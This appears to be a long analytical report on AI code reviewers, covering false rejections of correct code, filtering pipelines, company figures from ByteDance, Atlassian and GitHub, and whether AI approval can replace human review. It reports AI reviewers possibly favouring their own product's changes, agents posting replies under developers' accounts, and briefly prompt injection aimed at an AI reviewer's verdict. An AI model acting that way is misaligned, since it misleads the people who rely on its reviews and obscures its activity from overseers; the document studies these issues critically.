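| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 61% | 48% | 74% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval functions and approved 4 of the buggy ones. With the full prompt, it rejected 120 correct functions and approved no buggy ones. The full prompt therefore prevented four false approvals but added 77 false rejections. On MBPP, the full prompt made Claude slightly more likely to reject code but no better at telling faulty code from correct code, since Claude's d′ was about 1.3 with either prompt.

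All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so writing the explanation probably didn't cause the rejections. The wording of the request seems to have changed the verdict. The full prompt requires an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which may suggest to the model that "no" is the expected answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of this one-sided wording from the effect of asking for a fix.

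Only the largest differences in the table are reliable. When the researchers ran the full prompt again for a later experiment, Claude's rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 36% to 46%. Gemini's fell from 34% to 25%, about the same as its rate with the direct prompt. GPT-4o and Llama stayed within three percentage points of their first results.

When the models rejected correct code, they mostly cited bugs that didn't exist. Of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48% cited a logic error, often without giving an input that would reveal it. Another 14% relied on a requirement missing from the description, 13% cited a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and 12% misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the objections may have been reasonable, since a short description can have more than one valid reading.

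A reviewer can be right to reject code and still mislead its author about what is wrong. GPT-4o's explanation matched the type of bug in only 58% to 71% of the buggy functions it correctly rejected, depending on the collection. In one example, a loop for counting digits stopped at the wrong value, but the model's explanation was that part of the logic was missing.

These models are old, and the functions are much simpler than a pull request. However, the much newer GPT models in *BOBA* also rejected about half of the correct code.

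### Testing the proposed fix

The researchers' remedy uses the model's own fix to check its verdict. When the model rejects a function and supplies a corrected version, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description.

| Original code | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same results | Approve, because the fix was unnecessary |
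| Passes | Fails | Approve, because the fix would break the code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Ask the model again up to twice, then keep the rejection if the matter is unresolved |

Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate with the full prompt fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. False approvals rose slightly for most models. GPT-4o went from approving no buggy functions on HumanEval to approving three (1.8%).

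This success depends on the benchmark's tests, which also define which functions count as correct. A live project has no such definitive tests, and a change has often passed the project's own tests before the review begins. In the session example, a reviewer might rightly object to the switch to milliseconds and propose restoring seconds. The original change passes the updated test, but the fix fails it because the test now expects milliseconds. The program would therefore reject the reviewer's objection and approve the faulty change, unless one of the extra tests happened to cover the worker.

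### How false alarms cost a reviewer its readers

In the earlier example of 200 changes, the reviewer caught 10 of the 30 faulty ones and flagged 34 of the 170 sound ones. Suppose a stronger instruction makes the reviewer catch 18 faulty changes but also flag 85 sound ones, half of the total.

| Measure | Original instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught | 10 | 18 |
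| False alarms | 34 | 85 |
| Precision | 23% | 17% |
| Faulty share of approved changes | 13% | 12% |

The stricter reviewer catches eight more faults but raises 51 more false alarms, and its approvals are hardly more trustworthy than the original reviewer's. If developers need ten minutes to check each flag, they spend 44 minutes per real fault with the original reviewer and 57 with the stricter one. The eight additional faults take an average of 74 minutes each.

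The gain also depends on developers still reading every flag. If they check all 44 flags from the original reviewer but only a random half of the stricter reviewer's 103, they will find 10 faults with the original and about 9 with the stricter one. The stricter reviewer is then less useful, even though its recall on a benchmark would be nearly twice as high.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and reports that developers facing many comments tend to ignore all of them. Inaccurate comments in the early stages also damaged trust in the tool. For *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, researchers interviewed and surveyed 50 experienced reviewers at a large technology company. One reported view was that "even one false positive can erode trust". Neither team measured how quickly readers stop paying attention,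 so there is no known precision below which an AI reviewer becomes useless.

### What a filter can and can't do

Many systems therefore let the reviewer flag freely, and they remove doubtful findings before anyone reads them. The table lists four common filters and the real faults each can discard.

| Filter | What it removes | Real faults it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against the code | Comments that the code contradicts or doesn't support | Faults whose evidence is in a file the filter can't see |
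| Removing duplicates | All but one of several similar comments | A second fault of the same kind elsewhere |
| Ranking by severity | Everything below the top few findings | A serious fault with a low score |
| Requiring evidence | Findings without cited code or a failing test | Faults that are hard to reproduce |

A filter can't add a fault that the reviewer missed. It improves precision only if it removes a larger share of the false findings than of the real ones. If the reviewer produces T real findings and F false ones, and the filter keeps a share a of the real ones and a share b of the false ones, then

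precision after filtering = aT / (aT + bF)

A filter that keeps the same share of real findings as of false alarms shortens the list without improving its precision. Suppose instead that it keeps 80% of the stricter reviewer's 18 real findings and 40% of its 85 false alarms. About 14 real findings and 34 false alarms remain, a precision of 30%. The original, milder reviewer also raised 34 false alarms but caught only 10 faults, so a strict reviewer with a good filter can outperform a mild one without a filter.

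Instructions for a reviewer or critic often require evidence, as in Qiu and Gill's revised protocol. Such requirements can lead a reviewer to report very little, as the ban on uncertain findings probably did with the agent in *AACR-Bench*.

### Scoring, merging and validation

The defect-focused system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 uses several filters in turn. It gives its agents the code slices described earlier, then works as follows:

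1. Three reviewers examine the slices. They score each of their comments from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how serious it is.
2. The system drops comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions, and keeps each reviewer's five most serious remaining comments.
3. A meta-reviewer merges the three lists and removes comments that only one reviewer made.
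4. A validator rereads the code, scores the merged comments again and drops the weak ones.

Another agent translates the surviving comments for international teams. The researchers tested the system on 45 C++ pull requests that had each caused a fault that cost the company money. They added 417 lines on average. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 405B and slices that trace the variables a function assigns values to. The first five rows are averages over three runs with a single reviewer.

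| Stage | Known bugs found, of 45 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 16.7 | 94% |
| Without nitpicks and doubtful problems | 15.0 | 92% |
| Ten most serious comments | 14.7 | 91% |
| Five most serious comments | 11.7 | 90% |
| Three most serious comments | 8.0 | 90% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 14 | 88% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 9 | 75% |

The false-alarm rate here is the share of comments about anything other than the known bug, averaged over the pull requests. It overstates the problem, because a correct warning about a different bug counts as a false alarm.

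Ranking by severity did little to separate comments about known bugs from the rest. Cutting the list from ten comments to three lost almost half of the bugs but lowered the false-alarm rate by only about one point, roughly what a random cut would do. Validation removed many more false alarms, but it also discarded 5 of the 14 bugs that had survived merging. The researchers attribute such losses to misleading context from earlier stages, comments attached to slightly wrong lines, limits on input length and random variation in the scores. Input length may have mattered most when the system used its longest slices and kept ten comments per reviewer, a setting in which validation reduced the bugs found from 16 to 6.

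A low false-alarm rate can also mean that the system has stopped commenting. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B in every role and the longest slices, validation lowered the rate from 88% to 47% but also reduced the number of bugs found from six to zero. If no comment identified a known bug, the rate can be below 100% only because pull requests without comments count as having no false alarms.

The validator's model mattered more than the reviewer's. With the 405B model reviewing and the 70B model validating, the system found one bug. With the 70B model reviewing and the 405B model validating, it found eight, at a false-alarm rate of 56%. Using the 405B model in both roles found only one more bug and raised far more false alarms. A team with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on the validator.

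Context affected the results both before and after filtering. A single reviewer's unfiltered comments covered about 11 of the 45 bugs when it saw only the diff, 14 with the enclosing function, 17 with the assigned-variable slices and 18 with the longest slices. With three reviewers and every filter, the totals were 5, 5, 9 and 9. Differences of one or two bugs mean little in a test this small. None of the earlier systems found more than one bug, so the claimed tenfold improvement over them is less impressive than it sounds.

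### A second model at ByteDance

ByteDance's system has a simpler design, in which one model, trained on 219 review rules, looks for violations and a second, trained on labelled comments, decides whether to keep each finding. The second model is meant to catch mistakes such as a complaint about an underscore in the name "basicInfoInstantHome", which has none.

The ByteDance team tested the pair on 1,397 cases, of which 767 broke a rule. The second model raised precision from 57% to 66% and lowered recall from 46% to 40%. The team reported these percentages to two decimals, which is precise enough to calculate how many correct and incorrect comments the second model removed.

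| Kind of problem | Correct comments, before and after | Wrong comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 132 → 102 | 113 → 46 |
| Maintainability and readability | 179 → 166 | 129 → 95 |
| Security | 20 → 19 | 14 → 12 |
| Performance | 18 → 18 | 7 → 7 |
| All | 349 → 305 | 263 → 160 |

The filter removed 103 wrong comments and 44 correct ones, 30 of which were about code defects. It discarded 23% of the correct warnings about defects but only 7% of those about maintainability and readability. Defects probably take more reasoning to confirm than a spelling mistake or a repeated block of code. Overall precision therefore doesn't show that most of the correct comments lost were the kind a team needs most. The labels are somewhat uncertain because ByteDance built both parts of the system from the same base model that judged which comments were correct.

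In a separate test on 400 comments, ByteDance compared a filter that explains its reasoning before deciding with one that decides first. The filter that reasons first kept 82% of the valid comments, and 66% of what it kept was valid, but it took 31 seconds per comment. The filter that decides first kept 69% of the valid comments, but 77% of what it kept was valid, and it took 1.7 seconds per comment. ByteDance chose the filter that decides first because it values precision over recall.

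After this check, the system groups similar comments and keeps one from each group at random, so developers don't read the same complaint repeatedly. But two nearly identical comments may be about separate faults, such as the same missing null check in two files, and a developer who sees only one comment may fix only that fault. ByteDance doesn't report how often this happens.

The company also removes whole rules if developers rarely act on them, which can eliminate correct but pointless advice, such as a warning about an unexplained number that nobody minds. It measures how often developers act with the "outdated rate", the share of comments whose flagged lines change afterwards. Removing unpopular rules helped raise the rate for Go code to 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for human reviewers' comments. However, how often developers act on a comment is a poor guide to how serious the problem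 is. Comments about SQL injection, a way for attackers to run their own database commands, had a rate of 11.5%, while comments about spelling errors had 31.5%. The low figure may reflect false alarms or a very small sample, since these were only 0.08% of all comments, and a team should check which before removing such a rule.

### Checking comments against the diff

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for Atlassian's code reviewer that compares each comment with the diff alone. In the paper's example, a change to a Java program moves a request for user data to the background, and the AI reviewer warns of SQL injection. The diff contains no database query, so the filter should remove the comment.

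People labeled 143 comments generated by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, and judged that 32 (22%) made at least one claim that the diff didn't support. The best filter, Gemini 3 told to argue both for and against each comment, reached an F1 of 0.85. A simpler prompt reached 0.82 and cost about 0.9 cents per comment. One of the published F1 values doesn't match its precision and recall, so these scores may be averages of separate F1 scores for supported and unsupported comments. If so, a filter that kept every comment would score about 0.68.

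Developers' reactions give a less favourable picture. Of the 557 rated comments that the team collected, developers had given 370 (66%) a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. Among the comments that the different versions of the filter kept, the thumbs-up share was only slightly higher, at 67% to 72%. These versions would also have removed 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked. The ratings are an imperfect measure of correctness, since developers may like a wrong comment or dislike a correct but trivial one. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe the filter as well aligned with developers' preferences, but these numbers give that claim little support.

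Some of the losses may result from how the filter defines an unsupported claim. Under its instructions, the diff must contain full evidence for every claim, and references to information outside the diff count as a sign of error. In the session example, a correct comment would point out that worker.py compares the result with 60. That line isn't in the diff, so the filter could remove the finding that the reviewer had searched the repository for. To judge such a comment fairly, a filter needs access to at least the files the reviewer used.

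## What AI reviews lead to in live projects

Public repositories and company records hold millions of AI reviews, along with the replies, edits and merges that followed. This data is useful for studying how developers treat AI comments, but of little use for studying rubber-stamping, because nobody has labelled each change as sound or faulty.

### Agents that review agents

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted how often AI tools review AI-written changes. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signs of an agent, such as an account belonging to the agent's vendor or a standard line in the pull request's description, and identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one review from an identifiable AI tool. The product that wrote the change reviewed 208,145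 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. These counts both include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

The counts are minimums, because many agents leave no signature. People or unsigned tools may have reviewed any of the other pull requests, and people may also have reviewed the 248,641. The growth is still clear, from fewer than 100 agent-written pull requests reviewed by AI tools in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third. Copilot was both author and reviewer in 80% of the same-product cases.

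Four products reviewed enough changes of both kinds for a comparison. One of them is Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, other products' changes | Comments per pull request, own product's changes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | 0.27 |

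Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's changes. The effect size, Cliff's delta, compares a random pull request from each group. It is the difference between the chance that the first has more comments and the chance that the second does, so 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means no overlap. All four values are small or negligible by the usual conventions. A minority of own-product pull requests with very many comments raised the averages, while most pull requests in the two groups had similar numbers of comments.

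Comment counts can't settle whether these products approve their own work too easily, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't check any change for defects. If Copilot's own changes had twice as many faults as the others it reviewed, 58% more comments would mean about a fifth fewer comments per fault. The extra comments could also be about trivial matters.

The groups also differ in ways that affect the number of comments, including the size of the changes, the programming language and the project. The code under review can make a large difference. CodeRabbit, a commercial product that reviews code but doesn't write it, labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's changes as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. Either the two agents write different kinds of code or teams give them different kinds of work.

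Different products may run the same model, and a single product may run several. Self-preference and shared mistakes, if they occur, come from the model, so a review by a different product could still be a model reviewing its own code.

A simpler problem may be that the counts include replies. GitHub records a reply in a review thread as a review comment, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't describe removing replies. When Devin answers a person's criticism of its code, the answer may therefore count as Devin reviewing its own code. That would inflate only the own-product column, and long discussions would produce the kind of extreme cases that raised the averages.

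Review speed is no better as evidence of rubber-stamping. The median first review arrived after 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own change and after 1.2 minutes when it reviewed another product's. Rubber-stamped reviews should be fast, but the same-product reviews may be slower only because Copilot, a slow reviewer, dominates that group. Usable times also existed for only 32% of the same-product reviews, compared with 79% of the others.

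*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of the agents' pull requests it examined. A lack of comments, like an approval, doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

### How often developers act on comments

Three studies tracked how developers responded to individual comments from AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three reviewers in 341 Python projects. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Atlassian's reviewer on the company's own code. Its authors all work for Atlassian, so its results are company claims.

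| Reviewer | Comments studied | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 31,073 that received a reply | The reply accepts the suggestion | 36% |
| Copilot | 45,668 | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 73% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 67% |
| Codex | 2,267 | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 55% |
| Rovo Dev | Those from one week in July 2025 | The flagged lines change in the next commit | 39% |
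| People at Atlassian | Those from the same week | The flagged lines change in the next commit | 44% |

The rates differ at least partly because their definitions differ. CodeRabbit's 36% covers only the comments that someone answered, which are 9% of the 332,693 it left in these projects. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees has more reason to write back. The overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers accepted none of the unanswered comments, to 94%, if they silently accepted all of them.

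The labelling also counted against CodeRabbit. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest into acceptances, discussions and rejections. They told it to label a reply a rejection unless the developer agreed with the suggestion or tagged a colleague, so a reply asking CodeRabbit to explain a comment counted as a rejection. By this method, developers rejected 56% of the comments and discussed 7% with colleagues.

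The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, or 12 points in all. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool improved, which is plausible because its underlying models changed several times. But a change in who replies, or in which comments they answer, could produce the same trend.

Cynthia and colleagues avoid the problem of unanswered comments by using GitHub's record of whether anyone marked a thread as resolved. They began with 54,791 comments in 342 projects and left out 78 from Claude and Devin as too few to compare. Marking a thread as resolved takes one click and no code change, so a developer can do it just to dismiss a comment. Developers also accept suggestions without resolving the thread. The team read 470 unresolved threads with replies and found that developers had accepted the suggestion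 in 114.

Copilot comments on different things from Cursor and Codex, so its first place doesn't make it the best of the three reviewers. Only 18% of its resolved comments concern functional defects, compared with 88% of Cursor's and 89% of Codex's. Developers are somewhat more willing to act on comments about easier subjects. Counting both resolved threads and replies such as "done", they acted on 74% of the comments about structure, documentation and naming and 67% of those about the program's behaviour. They acted on 84% of the few comments that gave no explanation, nearly all of which were about small matters such as documentation and layout.

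Convenience also affects whether developers act on a comment. They acted on 76% of the comments that included an edit they could apply directly on GitHub and 65% of those that didn't. A vendor could raise its resolution rate without finding more bugs by attaching more ready-made edits and commenting on more spelling mistakes.

### Reasons for rejecting a comment

Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assign one reason to each of the 17,500 rejections, based on what the developer wrote.

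| Reason for the rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The reported problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the pull request's purpose | 10.0% |
| Someone had already made or planned the change | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a function that fetches data from a server. The developer replied that the team was deliberately leaving it out during the prototype phase. The advice was technically sound, but the reviewer lacked information about the project's stage. In another case, the reviewer warned that a page might keep requesting data forever. The developer answered that the server controls whether there is another page of data, so the loop would end.

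In the Python projects, developers most often cited design decisions when they did not accept a suggestion. Cynthia and colleagues read 114 threads in which the suggestion was accepted and 356 in which it was not. Of those 356, 112 involved design decisions and 67 involved incorrect suggestions. One reviewer recommended handling a missing value, but the developer explained that the team had discussed it and wanted the program to fail with an error instead. Another objected that an alert stayed on the screen until the next page load, which was the intended behaviour.

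Core developers, the projects' most active contributors, cited a design decision in 29% of their sampled threads, compared with 17% for other contributors. They also made over 72% of the design-based rejections, but they wrote most of the sampled replies. The paper's summary misstates this figure as the share of comments that core developers rejected for design reasons.

The CodeRabbit figures give only limited support to the idea that reviewers need more access to the repository. Lin and colleagues attribute 43% of the false alarms to misreading the code under review, 43% to a poor grasp of how the system as a whole is meant to work, and just 10% to code in files the reviewer couldn't see. In one misreading, CodeRabbit warned that a function used two names without importing them, although the developer had already deleted the function. Opening more files wouldn't have prevented that mistake.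 A record of design decisions might help with the false alarms that come from misunderstanding the system.

All these reasons come from developers, and nobody tested whether the developers were right. Suppose a reviewer objects to the change from seconds to milliseconds in the session example. The developer might truthfully answer that the new unit is intentional. Lin and colleagues' method would then classify the comment under deliberate choices, but the worker would still fail to renew its sessions. In some of the 17,500 rejections, developers may have dismissed a correct warning.

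Predicting which comments developers will reject has proved difficult. The best of the small models that Lin and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 76%, with 68% precision and 87% recall. If rejections were as common in the test comments as in the whole collection, predicting a rejection every time would reach an F1 of about 72%, and a filter built on the best model would hide about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed.

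### Company figures from Atlassian and GitHub

Atlassian's AI code reviewer ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a year-long evaluation of more than 54,000 comments. In the final week, developers changed the flagged lines after 38.7% of the tool's comments and 44.5% of human reviewers' comments. Atlassian says elsewhere that a filter raised the tool's rate to between 40% and 45%, close to its figure for human reviewers.

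Atlassian trained that filter on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled with whether it had led to a code change. The filter therefore selects comments that are likely to lead to a code change, which is the same outcome the company then measures. This is sensible if the comments developers act on are the ones that matter most, but ByteDance's figures for spelling and SQL injection give reason to doubt that they are.

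The resolution rate is a poor measure of detection, as a second result in the same paper shows. The team also tested Rovo Dev on 1,468 past pull requests on which people had left useful comments. The tool made at least one comment that matched a human comment in location and meaning on only 7% of them. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues point out that a comment can be useful without matching a person's, and the resolution rate supports this. But developers can act on nearly as large a share of a tool's comments as of their colleagues' even when the tool misses most of what the colleagues noticed. CR-Bench found a similar gap between useful comments and detected bugs.

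Atlassian also reports that the tool speeds up reviews. Pull requests with Rovo Dev comments took a median of 14.4 hours to complete, compared with 20.7 hours for those without, and had an average of 2.9 human comments instead of 4.5. But the pull requests weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The tool may comment less often on changes that are hard to assess, which would take people longer to review anyway.

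To address this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared the 52 weeks before the tool's wide release with the 24 weeks after it. Both completion time and human comments fell significantly. This is better evidence that something changed, although other changes at the company around that time could have contributed.

The paper interprets the drop in human comments as a sign of a lighter workload. If the tool catches the small problems first, people have less to write. But people who trust the tool too much would also write fewer comments and approve changes sooner. The evaluation doesn't count the faults that got through before and after the release, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart. Its evidence for better software quality is favourable remarks from users, such as one whose typo the tool had caught. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research on agent-written pull requests,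 where AI involvement sped up decisions without reliably improving review quality.

GitHub says that Copilot now performs more than one in five code reviews on its site and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. It also says that 71% of Copilot's reviews contain "actionable feedback" and the other 29% contain no comments. The average review has 5.1 comments.

GitHub presents the silence as restraint, on the principle that no comment is better than a useless one. That description fits only if the code is sound. At this rate, Copilot would stay silent in 58 of 200 reviews. If 15% of those 58 changes were faulty, about nine faulty changes would pass without a comment. GitHub's figure is also compatible with none passing, which would be the case if Copilot could tell sound code from faulty code perfectly.

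GitHub tests Copilot on known code problems, but its announcement gives no detection rate. It does report relative changes in developers' ratings. Positive feedback rose by 8.1% when Copilot began exploring repositories, and by 6% when GitHub switched to a stronger reasoning model, which made reviews 16% slower. Without the starting level or the number of ratings, it's hard to say how large these improvements are. Anthropic's figures for its own pull requests don't include a detection rate either.

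### What acceptance and resolution rates measure

An acceptance rate is the share of a reviewer's comments that are accepted, so it doesn't account for faults the reviewer misses. Suppose that 30 of 200 changes are faulty and the reviewer's only comments are ten spelling corrections. If the authors make all ten, the acceptance rate is 100%, even though all 30 faulty changes pass.

The rate also depends on who receives the comments. If an author agent applies every comment it gets, and people accept a share h of theirs, the overall rate is

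A = s + (1 − s) · h

where s is the share of comments that go to the agent. With h at 40%, a project that hands half of its comments to such an agent will record an acceptance rate of 70%. The reviewer is no better than before. The agent may even be making the code worse, as GPT-5.5's reviews did to some of Claude's working drafts.

Researchers can't always tell whether a person or an agent responded to a review. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Codex wrote all 6,426 comments that opened a review thread on the code. Agents also posted 782 of the 790 replies while logged in as the developers, so GitHub's records list those replies under ordinary user accounts.

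An extreme project like this one doesn't show how common the practice is, but a study that identifies people by account type would count all 782 replies as human opinions. For part of their analysis, Cynthia and colleagues excluded comments that AI accounts had resolved. This filters out agents that use their own accounts, but not those that use a person's account.

Changes to the flagged lines are another uncertain sign of a repair. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four revisions:

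1. The author reformats the flagged line, and the function still accepts −3.
2. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but lets zero through.
3. The author moves the check into a helper function and corrects it, which fixes the problem.
4. Someone edits the helper, and the main function accepts zero again.

The problem remains until the third revision. A measure based on changed lines would record a success at the first revision, and that result would never change. A test of the reviewer's own example, −3, would pass from the second revision onwards.

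Alenezi built 441 short histories of this kind from small Python programs and checked the code after every revision. In 73% of the cases where a problem was still present, the changed-line rule had marked it as resolved. Alenezi chose the mix of revisions, and many of them only changed the appearance of the code, so the 73% isn't an estimate of how often the rule fails in real projects, but it does show that the errors can be large when such edits are common.

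Alenezi instead proposes turning each review comment into tests and rerunning them whenever the code they depend on changes. An AI agent that saw only the comment and the original code wrote three tests per comment. With all three, the share of remaining problems wrongly marked as resolved fell to 13%, compared with 36% when only the first test was used. The tests have to cover more than the reviewer's example.

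*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examines 4,486 AI comments in 51 real projects. A language model compares the file the reviewer saw with the version the team merged, and decides whether the changes address the comment. If the model judges correctly, this method should catch purely cosmetic edits. It would still miss a later change that brings the problem back.

Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so those ratings come from a small group that may not be typical. A developer can also like a comment without thinking it is correct. One Atlassian user called a Rovo Dev comment a "Good suggestion" but "Incorrect", and added that it had drawn attention to something worth explaining in the code.

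### Following reviews to later bugs

The most direct evidence would compare how the code behaved before and after a review. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tried this on 12 past GitHub issues. One company's model reviewed a patch written by another company's model, and the system decided which objections to act on. Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. Four of the final patches passed the hidden tests, and all four had passed before the review, so the review didn't change any results.

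With only 12 issues, the experiment can't show that such reviews are useless, and its authors don't claim it does. Some of the tests may also have required things that were in neither the issue nor the repository, in which case no reviewer could have helped. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, by contrast, Claude's reviews turned 26 of GPT-5.5's failing drafts into passing ones.

Live projects have no hidden tests, but they have later bug reports. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend linking AI reviews to subsequent commits, test results, merges and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). Pereira and colleagues' method of tracing a bug fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug could provide part of that link. Researchers could collect merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, identify those that later needed a fix, and check whether the tool had flagged the fault. This would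 separate faults the tool missed from faults it flagged but developers ignored. No current acceptance rate can distinguish those ignored warnings from false alarms.

Such a study would also need to count the faults that reviews led developers to fix before merging, or it would examine only the tool's failures. The researchers would need to sort reverts by cause, since a team may undo a sound change because its plans have changed. Undiscovered faults would make the reviewer look better than it is, so the researchers would have to wait months after each merge before counting.

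## Whether an AI review can count as approval

A project can use an AI review as advice, as a blocking check, or as sufficient approval. Advice goes to a person who decides whether to merge. A blocking check can stop a change, but a person must still approve every change that passes. Sufficient approval lets a change merge without further review.

| Use | If the AI misses a defect | If the AI raises a false alarm |
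|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person may still catch it | The person spends time dismissing it |
| Blocking check | The person may still catch it | A sound change waits until someone overrides the block |
| Sufficient approval | The defect is merged | A person reads a change that could have skipped human review |

An AI reviewer used as a blocking check does harm mainly through false alarms, so it should flag changes sparingly. If its approval is enough to merge a change, the main harm comes from missed defects, and it should flag changes readily. Shen and colleagues' prompt encouraged approval, which suits a blocking check. The reviewers using it accepted 59% of the wrong patches, all of which would be merged if the reviewers' approval were enough.

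How much a person adds depends on how carefully they read. In the earlier example, 30 of 200 changes are faulty. The AI flags 34 sound changes and catches either 10 faults or 22, which is close to the best published rate. Suppose that a person catches half of the faults in whatever they read, that their misses are independent of the AI's, and that authors fix every fault either reports.

| Arrangement | Faults merged, AI catches 10 | Faults merged, AI catches 22 | Changes a person reads |
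|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 15 | 15 | 200 |
| Person with AI advice | 10 | 4 | 200 |
| AI approval suffices, person reads flagged changes | 20 | 8 | 44 or 56 |

The stronger AI alone merges fewer faults than the person alone, but twice as many as the two together. The pair's advantage depends on the person reading independently. If the person assumes that changes the AI didn't flag are fine, and catches only a tenth of the faults it missed, the pair merges 18 faults with the weaker AI or 7 with the stronger one. That is hardly fewer than either AI merges alone, and the person still has to read 200 changes.

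### The case for dropping human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. He presents no new data and rests his argument on three claims:

1. Agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people can. The goals are finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes.
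2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because people can neither judge such code properly nor keep up with it.
3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

The evidence for the first claim is weakest on whether agents can judge code. Monperrus cites their success at solving SWE-bench issues, which measures writing code rather than judging it. He also cites CodeReviewer as producing comments comparable to those of trained people, but Zeng and colleagues found that it raised only 11% of the changes human reviewers had asked for. In his research agenda, he calls for a controlled comparison of agents and people, and concedes that claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence" until someone runs one. To spread knowledge, he proposes that agents write explanations on demand, but he expects teams to need pair programming and mentoring to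 replace the conversations they lose. Those also take people's time, which reduces the saving.

The second claim is stronger. Monperrus argues that agents write plausible code whose errors a person can't see by reading a diff, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He cites a 2015 paper for this, which predates coding agents, but newer evidence from one mid-sized software company partly supports him.

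However, agents can be careless reviewers too. Yang and colleagues found that their agents spent only 8% of their turns running code and mostly read and searched, much as a person would. They opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. The models also made a mistake that Monperrus attributes to people. In one change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, they all endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

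His third claim compares costs with benefits. According to research he cites, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". But repeated runs of a model can give different verdicts, and the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' study took about ten minutes per change. It cost about three dollars per change, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

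Monperrus predicts that the benefit of human review will shrink as people catch fewer and fewer defects that agents miss. Yang and colleagues' figures support the direction of this prediction. People had caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs in their benchmark before the merge. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 205 of those 500, and Claude Opus 5, released five months later, missed about 102. A human reviewer therefore still adds a good deal, at least with this mix of bugs. Monperrus doesn't estimate how much harm a defect does when it reaches users, so his argument can't show that the remaining benefit is worth less than the reviewer's time.

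In answer to the objection that AI reviewers miss defects, Monperrus would require several independent agents to agree before a change is approved, and would train reviewers to admit uncertainty. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by pooling three reviews. Pools from three different models caught about 60% of the bugs and pools from a single model caught 61%, so using different models did not help in that test. However, an agent merged the findings there, while Monperrus would require unanimous approval, which could stop more faulty changes but also raise more false alarms.

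Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI reviewer in the code it reads. This is a serious problem if the AI's approval is enough to merge a change, because the attacker then has to manipulate only one verdict. If the AI can only give advice or block a merge, the attacker would also have to get past a person.

On accountability, he compares agent approval to automated tests and security scanners, which already block releases without a named person being responsible for each decision. The comparison suits an agent that blocks changes better than one that approves them, because a passing test shows only that the code has one stated behaviour, and approval means that the whole change is fit to merge.

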